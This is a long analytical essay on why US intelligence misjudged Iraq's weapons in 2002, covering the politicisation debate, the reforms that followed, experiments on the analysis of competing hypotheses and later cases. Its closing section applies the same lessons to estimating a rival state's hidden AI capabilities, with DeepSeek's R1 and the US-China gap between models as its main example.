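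Analysts may have read ambiguous evidence as a sign of Iraqi weapons to please their superiors, or because they feared missing another attack. Outsiders would have trouble telling these motives apart, and the analysts might too. Jervis points to British estimates of German strength in the 1930s, which changed after British policy changed even though nobody had given explicit orders. Psychologists call it motivated bias when people come to believe what suits them.

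Analysts could also defer to confident leaders because they sincerely believed those leaders knew more. Jervis quotes a senior military intelligence officer who said that when Vice President Cheney declared "We are sure", lower-ranking people assumed he had seen secret reports that they had not. Cheney had seen additional material, but much of it was wrong.

### Whether new evidence explains the shift in 2002

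FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011) presents the political scientist Joshua Rovner's argument that political pressure made the estimates worse. He distinguishes direct politicisation, in which officials bully analysts, from indirect politicisation, in which they signal what they want and what will happen to those who resist. He argues that until mid-2002 analysts suspected that Iraq had kept small quantities of banned weapons but were candid about how little they knew. From that summer, he says, officials repeatedly asked the same questions and the estimates became more ominous. By his account, Tenet later admitted that papers for policymakers had been less cautious than the CIA's internal documents.

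The Carnegie Endowment concluded that the sharp change in the intelligence estimates in 2002 suggested undue influence by policymakers. Jervis replies that much of the change followed new reports, including those about the aluminum tubes and those from the informant Curveball. He adds that the Clinton-era and Bush-era estimates differed less from each other than either did from the truth.

The new reports explain much of the greater alarm about nuclear and biological weapons, but not all of the greater certainty. As Rovner points out, the 500-ton maximum for chemical agent came from the size of Iraq's old stockpile. In September, the DIA had written that it had no reliable information on whether Iraq was producing chemical weapons, weeks before it joined the other agencies in stating flatly that Iraq had them. Pressure is a plausible reason for the added certainty, but the agencies were also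 working to a three-week deadline and condensing a long text into a short summary.

Accounts of one high-level source also conflict. According to Rovner, French intelligence had recruited Naji Sabri, Iraq's foreign minister. Sabri reportedly said through intermediaries that Iraq had no mobile biological plants and would need at least 18 to 24 months to build a crude nuclear warhead, even with imported material. Rovner writes that the CIA was not interested and someone at its headquarters told an officer who wanted to discuss the reports, "It's about regime change."

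But Jervis writes that top officials took reports from a source, apparently Sabri, as powerful confirmation that Iraq had weapons. Tenet said in 2004 that this information had influenced his thinking. The two accounts of what Sabri said cannot both be fair, so the episode is weak evidence that the CIA suppressed the truth. Either way, his reports could not have influenced most analysts, because the CIA did not share the reports at the working level.

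### The Downing Street memo and public statements

On 23 July 2002 Richard Dearlove, the head of Britain's MI6, briefed Tony Blair and his advisers on recent talks in Washington. According to the minutes, he said that Bush wanted to remove Saddam by force and justify it by "the conjunction of terrorism and WMD", but that the intelligence and facts were "being fixed around the policy". The minutes became known as the Downing Street memo after a newspaper published them in 2005.

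Jervis argues that the last remark was about al-Qaeda. British and American intelligence agreed almost completely about Iraq's weapons, so Dearlove would hardly have said that the Americans needed pressure to reach a conclusion he shared. Jervis may be right, but the minutes mention weapons as well as terrorism, and an analyst can be under pressure to say something that others sincerely believe. At the same meeting, the head of the armed forces said the military was asking what would happen if Saddam used such weapons on the first day of a war. The people in the room evidently did not think the weapons were invented. The memo is good evidence of the White House's intentions, but an aide's note of Dearlove's brief remark cannot show what American analysts did.

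Officials can also distort intelligence after the analysts have finished with it. Blair told Parliament that the intelligence was "extensive, detailed, and authoritative", although it was thin. Jervis notes that Blair also publicised a claim that Saddam could use chemical weapons within 45 minutes, without explaining that it referred to short-range battlefield weapons. As the government prepared its public dossier, a press officer in Blair's office wrote that the more the government advertised that "unsupported assertions" came from intelligence, "the better".

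In June 2008 the Senate committee finally published its comparison of American officials' statements with the intelligence. It found that the agencies' reports had generally supported what officials said about Iraq's weapons, but officials had often left out the disagreements and uncertainty. The intelligence had not supported their suggestions of a partnership between Iraq and al-Qaeda, and had contradicted their claims that Saddam was prepared to give weapons to terrorists. Republicans who opposed the report said it ignored similar statements by Democrats.

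Jervis sees this kind of distortion as a substitute for pressure on analysts, since officials have to twist intelligence only when analysts have not given them what they want. By that reasoning, officials exaggerated more about al-Qaeda because the analysts had refused to. But if pressure had already shaped the weapons analysis, officials would also have had little need to exaggerate it. The 2008 findings are therefore much better evidence of how officials behaved than of why the analysts were wrong.

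### Foreign services and the al-Qaeda comparison

Foreign services provide a better test, because French or Russian analysts had no reason to please the White House. Jervis writes that all intelligence services, including those of countries that opposed the war, appear to have believed that Iraq had active programmes. This is strong evidence that pressure was not the whole cause, but weaker evidence that misleading intelligence caused the error, because the services shared reports and so were not fully independent. Jervis also thinks the foreign services may have been less confident than the Americans, as one would expect if pressure mainly raised the Americans' confidence.

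Jervis's other main comparison is with the agencies' judgment that Saddam had no close relationship with al-Qaeda. Officials repeatedly challenged that view, and the Defense Department set up a unit to look for such a relationship, but the agencies did not give in. They also warned, without being asked, that Iraq would be hard to govern after an invasion. Jervis suggests that if pressure had been the weapons analysts' problem, they should have been able to resist it too.

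In Duck of Minerva's *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis*, the political scientist Daniel Nexon objects that an official who has just refused a superior on one subject may be less willing to do so on another. Analysts already suspected that Iraq had weapons, so they could also go along with the administration without saying anything they thought false. Their resistance over al-Qaeda suggests that pressure could not easily make them reverse a firm judgment, but pressure might still have made them overstate one they already held.

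Most of the dissent within the government came from analysts at the State Department and the Air Force. This was unexpected, because both belonged to the policymaking side of government, while the CIA was supposed to be independent. Perhaps Powell protected the State Department's analysts, or the CIA came under the most pressure because the public associated intelligence with it. Even so, several analysts were able to dissent while working in a department run by members of the administration.

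### Jervis's argument from plausibility

Jervis gives the fullest version of the third explanation. He admits that the analysts made serious mistakes, but argues from three premises that careful analysts would have made the same basic judgment.

He first notes that Saddam had built forbidden weapons and used chemical ones successfully. Saddam still had the money, technicians, purchasing network and motive to rebuild, and he had no other obvious reason to obstruct inspectors. Active programmes were therefore a plausible explanation for Saddam's behaviour.

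Jervis argues that no rival explanation was well supported at the time, partly because the truth was so strange. Iraqi scientists failed to account for missing anthrax because they had dumped it near one of Saddam's palaces and feared his anger. By the end of 2002, Saddam had stopped expecting an American invasion. Iraq was reluctant to document its use of chemical weapons against Iran because it feared lawsuits. Jervis thinks an analyst who had proposed all this before the war might have won praise for imagination but would not have persuaded anyone.

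His third premise is that better analysis would have made the agencies less certain without reversing their conclusion. He thinks the most reasonable estimate would have been that Iraq probably had active programmes and a small stock of chemical weapons, and perhaps biological ones. The agencies would have stated openly that this judgement rested more on Iraq's past than on recent evidence.

Whether the third premise holds depends on how strongly one believed Iraq had the weapons before considering the new evidence. In an example with invented numbers, analysts who take the tubes and Curveball at face value multiply their odds that the weapons exist by 16, while careful analysts multiply theirs by only 1.5. The careful analysts then multiply their odds by 0.3 because the inspectors found nothing.

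| Belief in active programmes | Starting at 80% | Starting at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| After taking the tubes and Curveball at face value | 98% | 94% |
| After reading the same evidence carefully | 86% | 60% |
| After the inspectors also find nothing | 64% | 31% |

An analyst who starts out 80 per cent sure that the programmes exist never stops thinking they probably do, as Jervis argues, but the inspectors' reports lead one who starts at 50 per cent to think they probably do not. A high starting belief was easier to justify for leftover chemical shells than for a nuclear programme, because the agencies had written in December 2000 that Iraq did not appear to have taken major steps to rebuild its nuclear programme.

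His argument is weakest on the nuclear programme for another reason. Without the tubes, according to the WMD Commission, the CIA and the DIA would not have judged that Iraq was rebuilding the programme. If they had understood the tubes correctly, they might well have joined INR in calling the evidence inadequate. INR did not say that Iraq had no programme, but its conclusion still differed from theirs, and policymakers would have found it much less alarming.

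Jervis partly concedes this in discussing the role of chance. Without Curveball, he thinks, the agencies would almost certainly have said that Iraq was seeking the ability to make biological weapons, but that they knew little about the programme's scale or whether Iraq had a stockpile. If a different CIA analyst had examined the tubes first, the nuclear judgment would probably have resembled INR's. His defence of the general suspicion of Iraq is convincing, but it doesn't extend to the estimate's most frightening claims.

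### Why nobody reconsidered

Jervis regards the winter of 2002–03 as perhaps the best evidence that politics affected the analysts, because the agencies hardly reacted when inspectors were reporting from inside Iraq for the first time in four years. He suspects that analysts stopped doing unbiased work once war looked certain. In *The mother of all post-mortems*, a 2017 article, he calls this a conjecture and adds that the Iraq case itself shows that plausible ideas can be false.

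Rovner thinks that publishing the estimates made them harder to correct, because the agencies would have had to admit a mistake in public. Both explanations may be partly right, but analysts who had long assumed Iraq was deceiving everyone would probably have dismissed the inspectors' reports even if no war had been planned. The agencies also softened their judgment about the drones in January 2003, so politics had not made revision impossible.

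### Judging the analysts with hindsight

Jervis asks whether the inquiries would have written the same reports if searchers had found weapons. He thinks few people would then have noticed that the agencies had been too certain or had failed to examine their assumptions. Because everyone now knows the conclusion was false, the reasoning behind it looks worse than it would have in 2002. He accuses the Senate committee in particular of almost always treating an inference as reasonable only if it turned out correct.

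One remedy for hindsight bias is to look for errors that an observer could have identified without knowing what was in Iraq. The DIA kept circulating a report from a man it had declared a fabricator, and NGIC judged the tubes unsuitable for rockets without knowing the size of Iraq's own rockets. These would have been bad mistakes even if Saddam had been hiding a bomb. But the failure to guess that he had secretly destroyed his weapons looks like an obvious omission mainly to people who know that he did.

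Studying only failures creates a similar problem. To show that a habit such as seeking agreement causes mistakes, a researcher would also have to examine successful estimates made in similar conditions.

### Whether a better estimate would have prevented the war

Wald thought the evidence for Iraqi weapons was very thin, and that if the estimate had said so, "we might be in a different place today". Jervis doubts it. Bush later said he would have invaded even if he had known the truth about Saddam's weapons. People are poor judges of what they would have done in other circumstances, but Jervis thinks Bush was essentially right about himself. Once Bush had moved towards war in the winter of 2001–02, an honest estimate could have shown only that there was no firm evidence of stockpiles or a nuclear programme, not that Saddam had given up or would not try again later.

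Pillar's experience also suggests that the decision did not depend on the agencies' advice. He coordinated their assessments of Iraq, but according to *Intelligence and U.S. Foreign Policy* in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, no policymaker asked him for one until about a year into the war. According to an account quoted by Duck of Minerva, neither Bush nor Condoleezza Rice, the national security adviser, read the whole October 2002 estimate at the time, and the government had begun its public campaign for war before the agencies wrote it. However, Bush received frequent briefings about Iraqi weapons, so intelligence could still have influenced him.

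A more candid estimate might have mattered more to the people whose support Bush wanted. Jervis doubts that Powell, many Democrats and many members of Britain's Labour Party would have backed the war if they had been better informed. But the Senate authorised force by 77 votes to 23, so 28 senators would have had to switch sides to defeat the resolution.

Losing British support might have done more damage. According to Jervis, American leaders valued it less for the troops than for its effect on opinion, especially in the United States. If Blair had failed to win over his own party, Bush could still have ordered the invasion, but he would have found it harder to defend at home.

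## The reforms that followed and whether they work

Most of the reforms after Iraq treated the error as a failure of method. In December 2004 Congress created a Director of National Intelligence to lead all the intelligence agencies, and made the new director's office (ODNI) responsible for the quality of their analysis. The WMD Commission added 74 recommendations three months later. ODNI then wrote two directives on how analysts must present their reasoning and sources. Their main rules closely match the faults in the Iraq analysis, but each rule leaves a gap.

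| Fault in 2002 | Rule now | Gap in the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody validated Curveball before analysts relied on him. | Papers should describe a source's access, validation, motives and possible deception. | Analysts take the description from the collecting agency's own report. |
| Doubts disappeared from summaries, and nobody defined "high confidence". | Papers must use standard words for probability and explain how good the evidence is. | No rule covers how to combine several uncertain steps. |
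| Analysts treated Iraqi deception as a given. | Papers should state the assumptions that hold an argument together. | An analyst has to notice an assumption before stating it. |
| Nobody seriously considered that Iraq had disarmed. | Papers should assess plausible alternatives. | Analysts decide what is plausible. |

### What the two directives require

Intelligence Community Directive 203, ODNI's *Analytic Standards* (2015), covers analysis by every US intelligence agency. It replaced a 2007 version. Later amendments strengthened the ombuds who hears analysts' complaints and made annual training compulsory. Analysts must describe their sources, express uncertainty, separate evidence from assumptions and consider alternatives. They must also address what matters to the reader, argue clearly, explain changes from earlier judgments, aim for accuracy and use charts or maps where these help.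 The rule on changes would have required the agencies to explain in October 2002 why they had raised their estimate of Iraq's chemical stockpile so sharply.

For probability, a paper must take its words from one of two parallel lists:

| First list | Second list | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Almost no chance | Remote | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | Highly improbable | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | Improbable | 20–45% |
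| Roughly even chance | Roughly even odds | 45–55% |
| Likely | Probable | 55–80% |
| Very likely | Highly probable | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | Nearly certain | 95–99% |

Analysts must not put a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, because readers confuse the two. Analysts following these rules might have replaced "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons" with "Iraq probably has some chemical weapons. We have low confidence in this judgment, because it depends mainly on Iraq's past behaviour and on gaps in its accounts."

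Standard terms for probability do not prevent layering. If an argument has three steps, and each is "likely" given the ones before, the chance that all three are right is between 17 and 51 per cent. In the directive's terms, the whole argument could be anything from "very unlikely" to a "roughly even chance".

Directive 206, ODNI's *Sourcing Requirements for Disseminated Analytic Products*, requires endnotes that identify each source precisely enough for a reader to find it. An agency that recalls a report should therefore be able to trace the papers that cited it. But the directive sets no procedure for recalling reports, so it would not by itself have made the DIA recall the fabricated report it left in circulation in 2002.

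ODNI also encourages, but does not require, a summary of the sources as a group, including which ones matter most and which corroborate each other. Readers of such a summary might have learned that most of the reporting on mobile plants came from one man. But the public would not have seen the summary, because agencies must remove the sourcing from any paper they publish.

An analyst who suspects political interference can complain to ODNI's ombuds, normally after trying their own agency's procedures. This may help someone whose manager has distorted a paper, but it can do little about the pressure Paul Pillar described, which leads analysts to choose slightly stronger words without noticing.

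Both directives still appear in ODNI's *Intelligence Community Directives*, an archived web list, with a notice that intelligence policies are under review.

### Competing hypotheses and the aluminium tubes

The agencies already had red teams in 2002, but nobody asked one to attack the belief that Iraq had active weapons programmes. The requirement to discuss alternatives in ordinary papers is harder to overlook. But it might not have produced the right answer. Jervis doubts that anyone would have found the truth about Saddam plausible.

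Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, devised the best-known technique for weighing alternatives, the analysis of competing hypotheses. In *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, he called it "surprisingly effective". The analyst lists the hypotheses across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then judges how well each piece of evidence fits each hypothesis. The analyst chooses the hypothesis with the least evidence against it and does not count evidence in favour, because such evidence often fits several hypotheses equally well.

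In this small version for the tubes, 0 means the evidence fits the hypothesis, 1 means it counts somewhat against it, and 2 means it counts strongly against it. The scores are illustrative.

| Evidence | Centrifuge | Rocket |
|---|---|---|
| Every measurement matches tubes that Iraq had declared for rockets | 1 | 0 |
| The walls are three times as thick as those of the closest Zippe rotor | 2 | 0 |
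| The tolerances are tighter than a rocket needs | 0 | 1 |
| Several tolerances are looser than a centrifuge needs | 1 | 0 |
| No reports show Iraq buying end caps or bearings | 1 | 0 |
| Iraq bought through middlemen | 0 | 0 |
| **Total against** | **5** | **1** |

The table shows that the use of middlemen doesn't help decide between the hypotheses, since it counts against neither. But the totals are crude. The first two rows overlap, since wall thickness is one of the matching measurements. The table has no place for Iraq's existing rocket programme, which used such tubes and made rockets a likely explanation before anyone measured them. It also leaves out the possibility that Iraq would use most of the tubes for rockets and divert the rest.

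A more serious problem is that the analyst chooses the scores. Someone convinced of Iraqi deception could call the matching measurements a cover story and assume that Iraq would machine the walls thinner and had hidden its other purchases. Those three changes remove four points and leave the hypotheses tied at one each. The CIA's checklist of the tubes' features had much the same form as this table, and filling it in reinforced the agency's mistake.

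### Experiments on the method

In *Confirmation Bias in Complex Analyses* (2004), Cheikes, Brown and colleagues gave 24 employees of a research corporation four batches of evidence, 60 pieces in all, about a 1989 explosion on the battleship USS Iowa. Half of the employees used Heuer's method. The researchers measured confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, as the correlation between a person's confidence in an explanation and how strongly that person thought the next batch supported it.

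Among people with no experience of intelligence analysis, the correlation was 0.77 without the method and 0.19 with it, a large improvement. Among experienced analysts, it was 0.18 without the method and 0.30 with it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Each of the four groups had only five or seven members. The comparison was also imperfect because people using the method scored the evidence as they read it, while the others scored it all at the end. Nobody has established what caused the explosion, so the experiment could not test accuracy.

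Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019) tested this method in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, with 50 British intelligence analysts who averaged 14 months in the job. Half, chosen at random, learned the method in a half-day session and then used it. All the analysts judged which of four fictional tribes a captured man belonged to, using 12 clues and each tribe's share of the population. If the clues are treated as independent, Bayes' rule gives the most likely tribe a probability of 46 per cent.

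| | With the method | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the likeliest tribe | 9 of 25 | 8 of 24 |
| Identified all 12 clues | 23 of 25 | 17 of 25 |
| Considered how well the clues distinguished between tribes | 20 of 25 | 8 of 25 |
| Used the tribes' population shares | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |

Random guessing would have produced about six correct choices in each group. The method made analysts more thorough about the clues, but it doesn't explain how to use the population shares, and most of those using it ignored them. Only five of the 25 counted just the evidence against each tribe, as instructed. The experiment therefore tested the method as busy people apply it after brief training, which is also how an agency would have to use it.

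The same analysts also gave each tribe a probability. The four figures should have added up to 100 per cent, but on average they came to 154 per cent without the method and 177 per cent with it. Across both groups, the average error was 23 percentage points per tribe. Rescaling each analyst's figures to total 100 per cent reduced the error to 15 points, and averaging the rescaled figures of all 50 analysts reduced it to 9. Someone who knew nothing and gave every tribe 25 per cent would have been wrong by 13.5 points. Averaging therefore helped far more than the method did. It might have helped less in 2002, when analysts shared the same presumption and many of the same sources, because averaging cannot remove an error that everyone makes.

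Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, tested a situation closer to the Curveball problem, with informants of varying reliability. Their 227 participants were Canadian graduates recruited online, not analysts. The method did not improve their performance on any of several tests of consistent reasoning. Karvetski and Mandel also describe an earlier experiment in which people using the method tended to treat two clues that always occurred together as independent evidence. Analysts who made that mistake would have counted Curveball's reports many times over.

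The participants in these experiments all received a complete list of hypotheses, but the analysts' list in 2002 lacked the true one. A procedure that made the analysts write down "Iraq has no weapons" might have been useful even if its scores were worthless. The experiments give agencies some reason to use the table to record what analysts considered, but no reason to trust its totals.

### The 2007 estimate on Iran

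*CIA Support to Policymakers* (Treverton, 2013) describes how the agencies applied their new procedures to an estimate of Iran's nuclear programme. Work on the estimate began in late 2006. According to its public version, *Iran* (2007), the heads of the collecting agencies had to submit formal assessments of their sources' strengths and weaknesses. The June 2007 draft repeated the agencies' 2005 judgment that Iran was seeking nuclear weapons.

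New information then led the agencies to stop and re-examine their work. Officials told reporters that a red team had considered whether Iran had planted the information. In November the agencies wrote, with high confidence, that Iran had halted its nuclear weapons programme in the autumn of 2003. They also had moderate-to-high confidence that it was at least keeping open the option of building a bomb. The Carnegie Endowment (2007) points out how much had changed since 2005, when the agencies had "high confidence" that Iran was determined to develop nuclear weapons. Now they said they did not know whether it intended to.

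James Phillips of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, complained that the public summary left out the evidence, so outsiders could not tell what had caused the reversal (Phillips (2008), in *The Iran National Intelligence Estimate*). One possible cause was overcorrection, with the agencies playing down a real threat for fear of repeating the Iraq mistake. The June draft is evidence against this. That fear should already have made the draft milder, but the agencies changed their judgment only after new information arrived.

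The main finding also held up. Senior officials were still repeating it in early 2012, and in December 2015 the IAEA concluded that Iran's coordinated weapons effort had taken place before the end of 2003. It also found that some work had continued until 2009, so the halt was less complete than the main finding suggested.

The agencies communicated the 2007 finding badly, however. In a footnote, they defined "nuclear weapons program" as weapon design and secret enrichment. This excluded Iran's declared enrichment plants, which were the main target of UN sanctions and could eventually supply fuel for a bomb. President Bush called the estimate's opening sentence "eye-popping", and Treverton reports that the footnote was overlooked in the furor. He thinks the agencies should have opened with a warning about what the estimate did not cover. They had made a similar mistake in 2002, when they buried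 the reasons for doubting that Iraq was dangerous.

### Syria's reactor and the dispute of 2025

Israel bombed a hidden building at Al Kibar in eastern Syria in September 2007. US intelligence officials told reporters the following April that they had high confidence it was a nuclear reactor, but low confidence that it belonged to a weapons programme. They had found no plant for extracting plutonium from its fuel and no work on a bomb. They assessed what the building was separately from what it was for, which the CIA had not done with Iraq's tubes, and the distinction affected policy. Bush wrote in his memoirs that he could not justify an attack unless his agencies told him that Syria had a weapons programme.

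The agencies may have been too cautious in this case. The officials also said the reactor was not set up to generate electricity and was poorly suited to research, which leaves few purposes other than making plutonium for weapons. "Low confidence" fairly described the shortage of direct evidence, but a reader could easily take it to mean that a weapons programme was unlikely. Under today's rules, analysts could have said the reactor was "likely" meant for weapons and explained separately why their confidence was low.

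In March 2025 the Director of National Intelligence, Tulsi Gabbard, told Congress that Iran was not building a nuclear weapon and that its supreme leader had not reauthorised the programme suspended in 2003. In June President Trump said that she was wrong and that Iran had been very close to a bomb. Israel attacked Iran that month, and the United States then bombed three nuclear sites.

Much of the disagreement was about whether "close" meant close to having the material for a bomb or close to building one. Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, which it could have enriched to weapons grade within weeks. Turning that uranium into a usable weapon would have taken longer, and the American agencies saw no sign that Iran's leader had decided to do so.

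The agencies had kept essentially the same judgment about that decision since 2007. They may have been right throughout, or their judgment may have hardened into a presumption, as the one about Iraq did. Under Directive 203, analysts are supposed to name the developments that would change their minds, which offers a way to check. The attacks made the judgment harder to test, since nobody can now observe what Iran would have done without them.

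It takes hundreds of judgments, not a few famous cases, to show whether the agencies are well calibrated, meaning that things they call 80 per cent likely turn out to be true about 80 per cent of the time. The standard probability words at least make such a test possible, which the wording used in 2002 did not.

### Why Libya went better

American intelligence had a notable success before any of these reforms. In December 2003 Libya announced that it would give up its nuclear and chemical weapons programmes, and foreign experts could then compare the agencies' estimates with what was there. The agencies had correctly identified the nuclear equipment Libya had bought, but were less accurate in judging how well Libya could use it. They were also right that Libya had chemical weapons, but overestimated the stockpile.

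The intelligence agencies knew about Libya's nuclear equipment largely because they had penetrated the smuggling network of Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani engineer who supplied the country's centrifuges. In its letter to the President, the WMD Commission credited the agencies' successes largely to "innovative and multi-agency collection techniques". In Iraq, the same agencies had no source of their own who reported on the weapons after 1998. The contrast suggests that access to a programme matters more than how analysts reason about it.

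### False alarms and missed programmes

Some critics of reform argue that intelligence agencies can only exchange one kind of error for another. A false positive is a conclusion that a hidden programme exists when it does not, and a false negative is a failure to detect one that does. With the same evidence, an agency that demands more proof will make fewer false accusations but miss more real programmes. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an agency examines 100 suspected programmes, of which 20 are real:

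| | Real programmes missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Low standard of proof | 2 | 32 |
| High standard of proof | 10 | 4 |
| Better evidence | 2 | 8 |

If the agency raises the standard, it avoids 28 false alarms but misses eight more real programmes. With better evidence, it can avoid 24 false alarms without missing any more real programmes.

The objection is correct about the standard of proof, but some of the mistakes over Iraq had nothing to do with that standard. If NGIC had looked up the size of Iraq's existing rockets, a false alarm would have been less likely, and Iraq would have found it no easier to hide a real centrifuge. Analysts can reduce both kinds of error by using the evidence they already have more carefully.

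Where the trade-off remains, stating the uncertainty lets policymakers choose a different standard for each decision. A 60 per cent chance of hidden weapons may justify keeping inspectors in a country but not invading it. If analysts report that the weapons exist without stating the uncertainty, they make that choice for policymakers.

This helps only if policymakers want to know about the uncertainty. The WMD Commission told the President that analysts "must be pressed to explain how much they don't know", and that he should ask what alternatives might also be true. The National Security Council did press the CIA about its nuclear case in January 2003, but the Council wanted a stronger case against Iraq.

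## Estimating what AI capabilities a rival state is hiding

An intelligence agency can observe a good deal of what a rival uses to build AI, but much less of the finished model, which is a computer file. Companies train AI models by running enormous numbers of calculations on specialised chips. The chips, electricity, buildings and skilled people this requires all leave traces.

| Sign | What outsiders can learn | What usually stays hidden |
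|---|---|---|
| Chip purchases | Roughly how much computing power a company or country has | Smuggled chips, and what the owner uses any of them for |
| Power supply and buildings | Where the large data centres are and how big they are | Small sites, and the purpose of a particular computing run |
| Hiring | Who works on AI, and for whom | What those people are working on |
| Research papers | Methods that researchers chose to publish | Newer training methods |
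| Released models | Abilities that anyone can test | Stronger models that the company has not released |

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) compares these inputs by how specialised they are and how large a physical footprint they have. AI chips are specialised and have a large footprint. Electricity also has a large footprint but has many other uses, while training data and algorithms have small footprints. An agency can therefore estimate a rival's computing power much better than the rival's skill in using that power.

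States can also exaggerate their AI capabilities. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) contrasts AI with nuclear weapons, whose power a state can demonstrate physically. Claims about AI are harder to check because it is software, and because some developers have concealed how much of their systems' work people were doing.

### Why a data centre is harder to interpret than a tube

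The dimensions of Iraq's aluminium tubes suited rockets better than centrifuges, but the chips in an AI data centre give no similar clue to their purpose. The same chips can run a chatbot, forecast the weather or help design weapons, and the operator can switch between these tasks without changing anything visible from outside. An inspector who counted every chip would learn what the data centre could do, but not what it was being used for.

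Secret purchasing is ambiguous too, for the same reason it was in Iraq. The United States restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China, so a Chinese company may have to use middlemen to buy them even if it only wants to run a shopping assistant.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that satellites find a large data centre that nobody can explain. Such a building turns up in 80 per cent of countries with a secret AI project and in 20 per cent of countries without one, so the likelihood ratio is 4. What an analyst should now believe depends on the starting point:

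| Belief in a secret project before looking | After finding an unexplained data centre | After looking and finding none |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 17% | 1% |
| 50% | 80% | 20% |

Counting cases shows why the first analyst should stay doubtful. Of 100 countries, 5 have a secret project, and 4 of those have an unexplained data centre. Of the 95 countries without a project, 19 also have an unexplained data centre. So only 4 of the 23 unexplained data centres belong to a secret project.

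Both analysts have used the evidence correctly, but they still disagree as much as a sceptic and a believer would. They need to compare their reasons for starting at 5 or 50 per cent, because more argument about the building will not settle the disagreement. Although 80 per cent of secret projects have such a building, this building is 80 per cent likely to hide a project only for someone who started at 50 per cent. The two probabilities are easy to confuse.

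The 20 per cent is the figure to worry about, because when companies everywhere are building data centres, more of these centres will puzzle foreign analysts for innocent reasons. If 60 per cent of countries without a secret project had an unexplained data centre, the two analysts should put the probability of a secret project at only 7 and 57 per cent. Whether a data centre counts as unexplained also depends on how hard someone has looked for an explanation. The Army's rocket experts found Iraq's tubes hard to explain as rocket parts because they did not know the size of Iraq's rockets.

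Three independent clues of this strength would raise the first analyst's estimate from 5 to 77 per cent. But three data centres from the same construction boom are not independent clues, since one innocent cause could explain all three.

### The surprise of DeepSeek's R1

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It performed almost as well as the best American models of that kind and cost much less to use. Stock markets fell around the world, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used to train AI, lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day. President Trump called R1 a "wake-up call" for American industry.

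Washington had been trying since 2022 to slow Chinese AI by restricting chip exports, so people wanted to know how many chips DeepSeek had and what it had spent. In its technical report on V3, the model from which it made R1, DeepSeek wrote that training had taken 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips and about 2.8 million chip-hours, which would cost $5.6 million at a rental price of $2 an hour. Alexandr Wang, then head of the American data company Scale AI, said he understood that DeepSeek had about 50,000 H100s, which the United States barred Nvidia from selling to China. The research firm SemiAnalysis also estimated about 50,000 chips, but thought they included weaker types designed to comply with the export rules.

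These numbers are consistent, because a company can own 50,000 chips and use 2,048 of them for one training run. The $5.6 million figure also covered only a single run. DeepSeek had said in the same report that the figure excluded earlier research and experiments, but many people repeated it as the cost of building the model.

Outsiders could partly check DeepSeek's account. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) estimates that training R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ calculations. Given the chip-hours DeepSeek reported, the chips would have run at roughly a fifth of their top speed, which is quite believable. The check is imperfect because estimates of this sort rely partly on what DeepSeek said about its training data. But it does show that the model can be explained without assuming a secret stock of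 faster chips.

DeepSeek disclosed more in September 2025, when *Nature* published its paper on R1. Turning V3 into R1 had cost another $294,000 and used 512 H800s, and the company acknowledged that it also owned some older A100 chips. It said the web pages in V3's training data might have contained answers written by OpenAI's models, but that it had not included them deliberately. These disclosures largely settled how R1 worked and what the final runs cost, but not how many chips DeepSeek owned, what it had spent on research, or whether it had deliberately trained on the output of American models.

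American officials still dispute the last point. In September 2026 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns*. They called the $5.6 million figure misleading because it left out the cost of data that DeepSeek had taken from American models.

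In 1991, inspectors discovered how much of Iraq's nuclear programme the intelligence agencies had missed. That discovery and the release of DeepSeek's R1 both taught analysts that a rival could be further ahead than they thought. But Iraq had hidden its programme, while DeepSeek had published V3 and its technical report weeks before the panic over R1. People who were surprised by R1 had mostly failed to read what was already public. Analysts can address that failure by reading more of what Chinese labs publish, rather than by assuming that China is hiding something.

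*Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) reports that several analysts thought DeepSeek's R1 strengthened the case for holding back Chinese AI with measures such as export controls, not for accelerating American work. It also cites evidence that Western observers had tended to overestimate Chinese AI, and notes that several scientists who built the atomic bomb later blamed their haste on wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress. A later evaluation by the AI standards centre at NIST, a US government laboratory, found DeepSeek's models behind American ones in performance, cost and security. The case that R1 has led to a fixed presumption of hidden Chinese strength is so far weak. The greater risk seems to be a presumption that Chinese progress must be stolen.

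### How far Chinese models trail

*China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models* traces the gap with an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines more than 50 tests. The Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington research group, published the paper in October 2026. The first three figures in the table are approximate readings from a chart. Two later estimates measure the gap in months and cover open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. The best open-weight models are Chinese.

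| Date | How far the best Chinese or open-weight model trailed |
|---|---|
| September 2023 | About 26 index points |
| January 2025 (R1) | About 3 points |
| November 2025 | About 9 points |
| Mid-2026 | 5 points (Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 against Anthropic's Claude Fable 5) |
| October 2026 | 6 to 7 months, in cybersecurity |
| December 2026 | About 3 months, across general benchmarks |

The October estimate comes from Epoch AI's "Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber" and the December one from Sebastian Raschka's "How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?". They are compatible, because a model can be nearly level in general ability and further behind at hacking. Aspen Digital's *Beyond Model Restrictions* reports that the British and American governments' AI institutes tested Kimi K3 together and found it significantly below the newest leading models on preliminary cyber tests.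 The measured gap will also be smaller just after a Chinese release than just after an American one. ABC News reports that Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on one index in July 2026 and ninth by September, because American companies had released new models in between.

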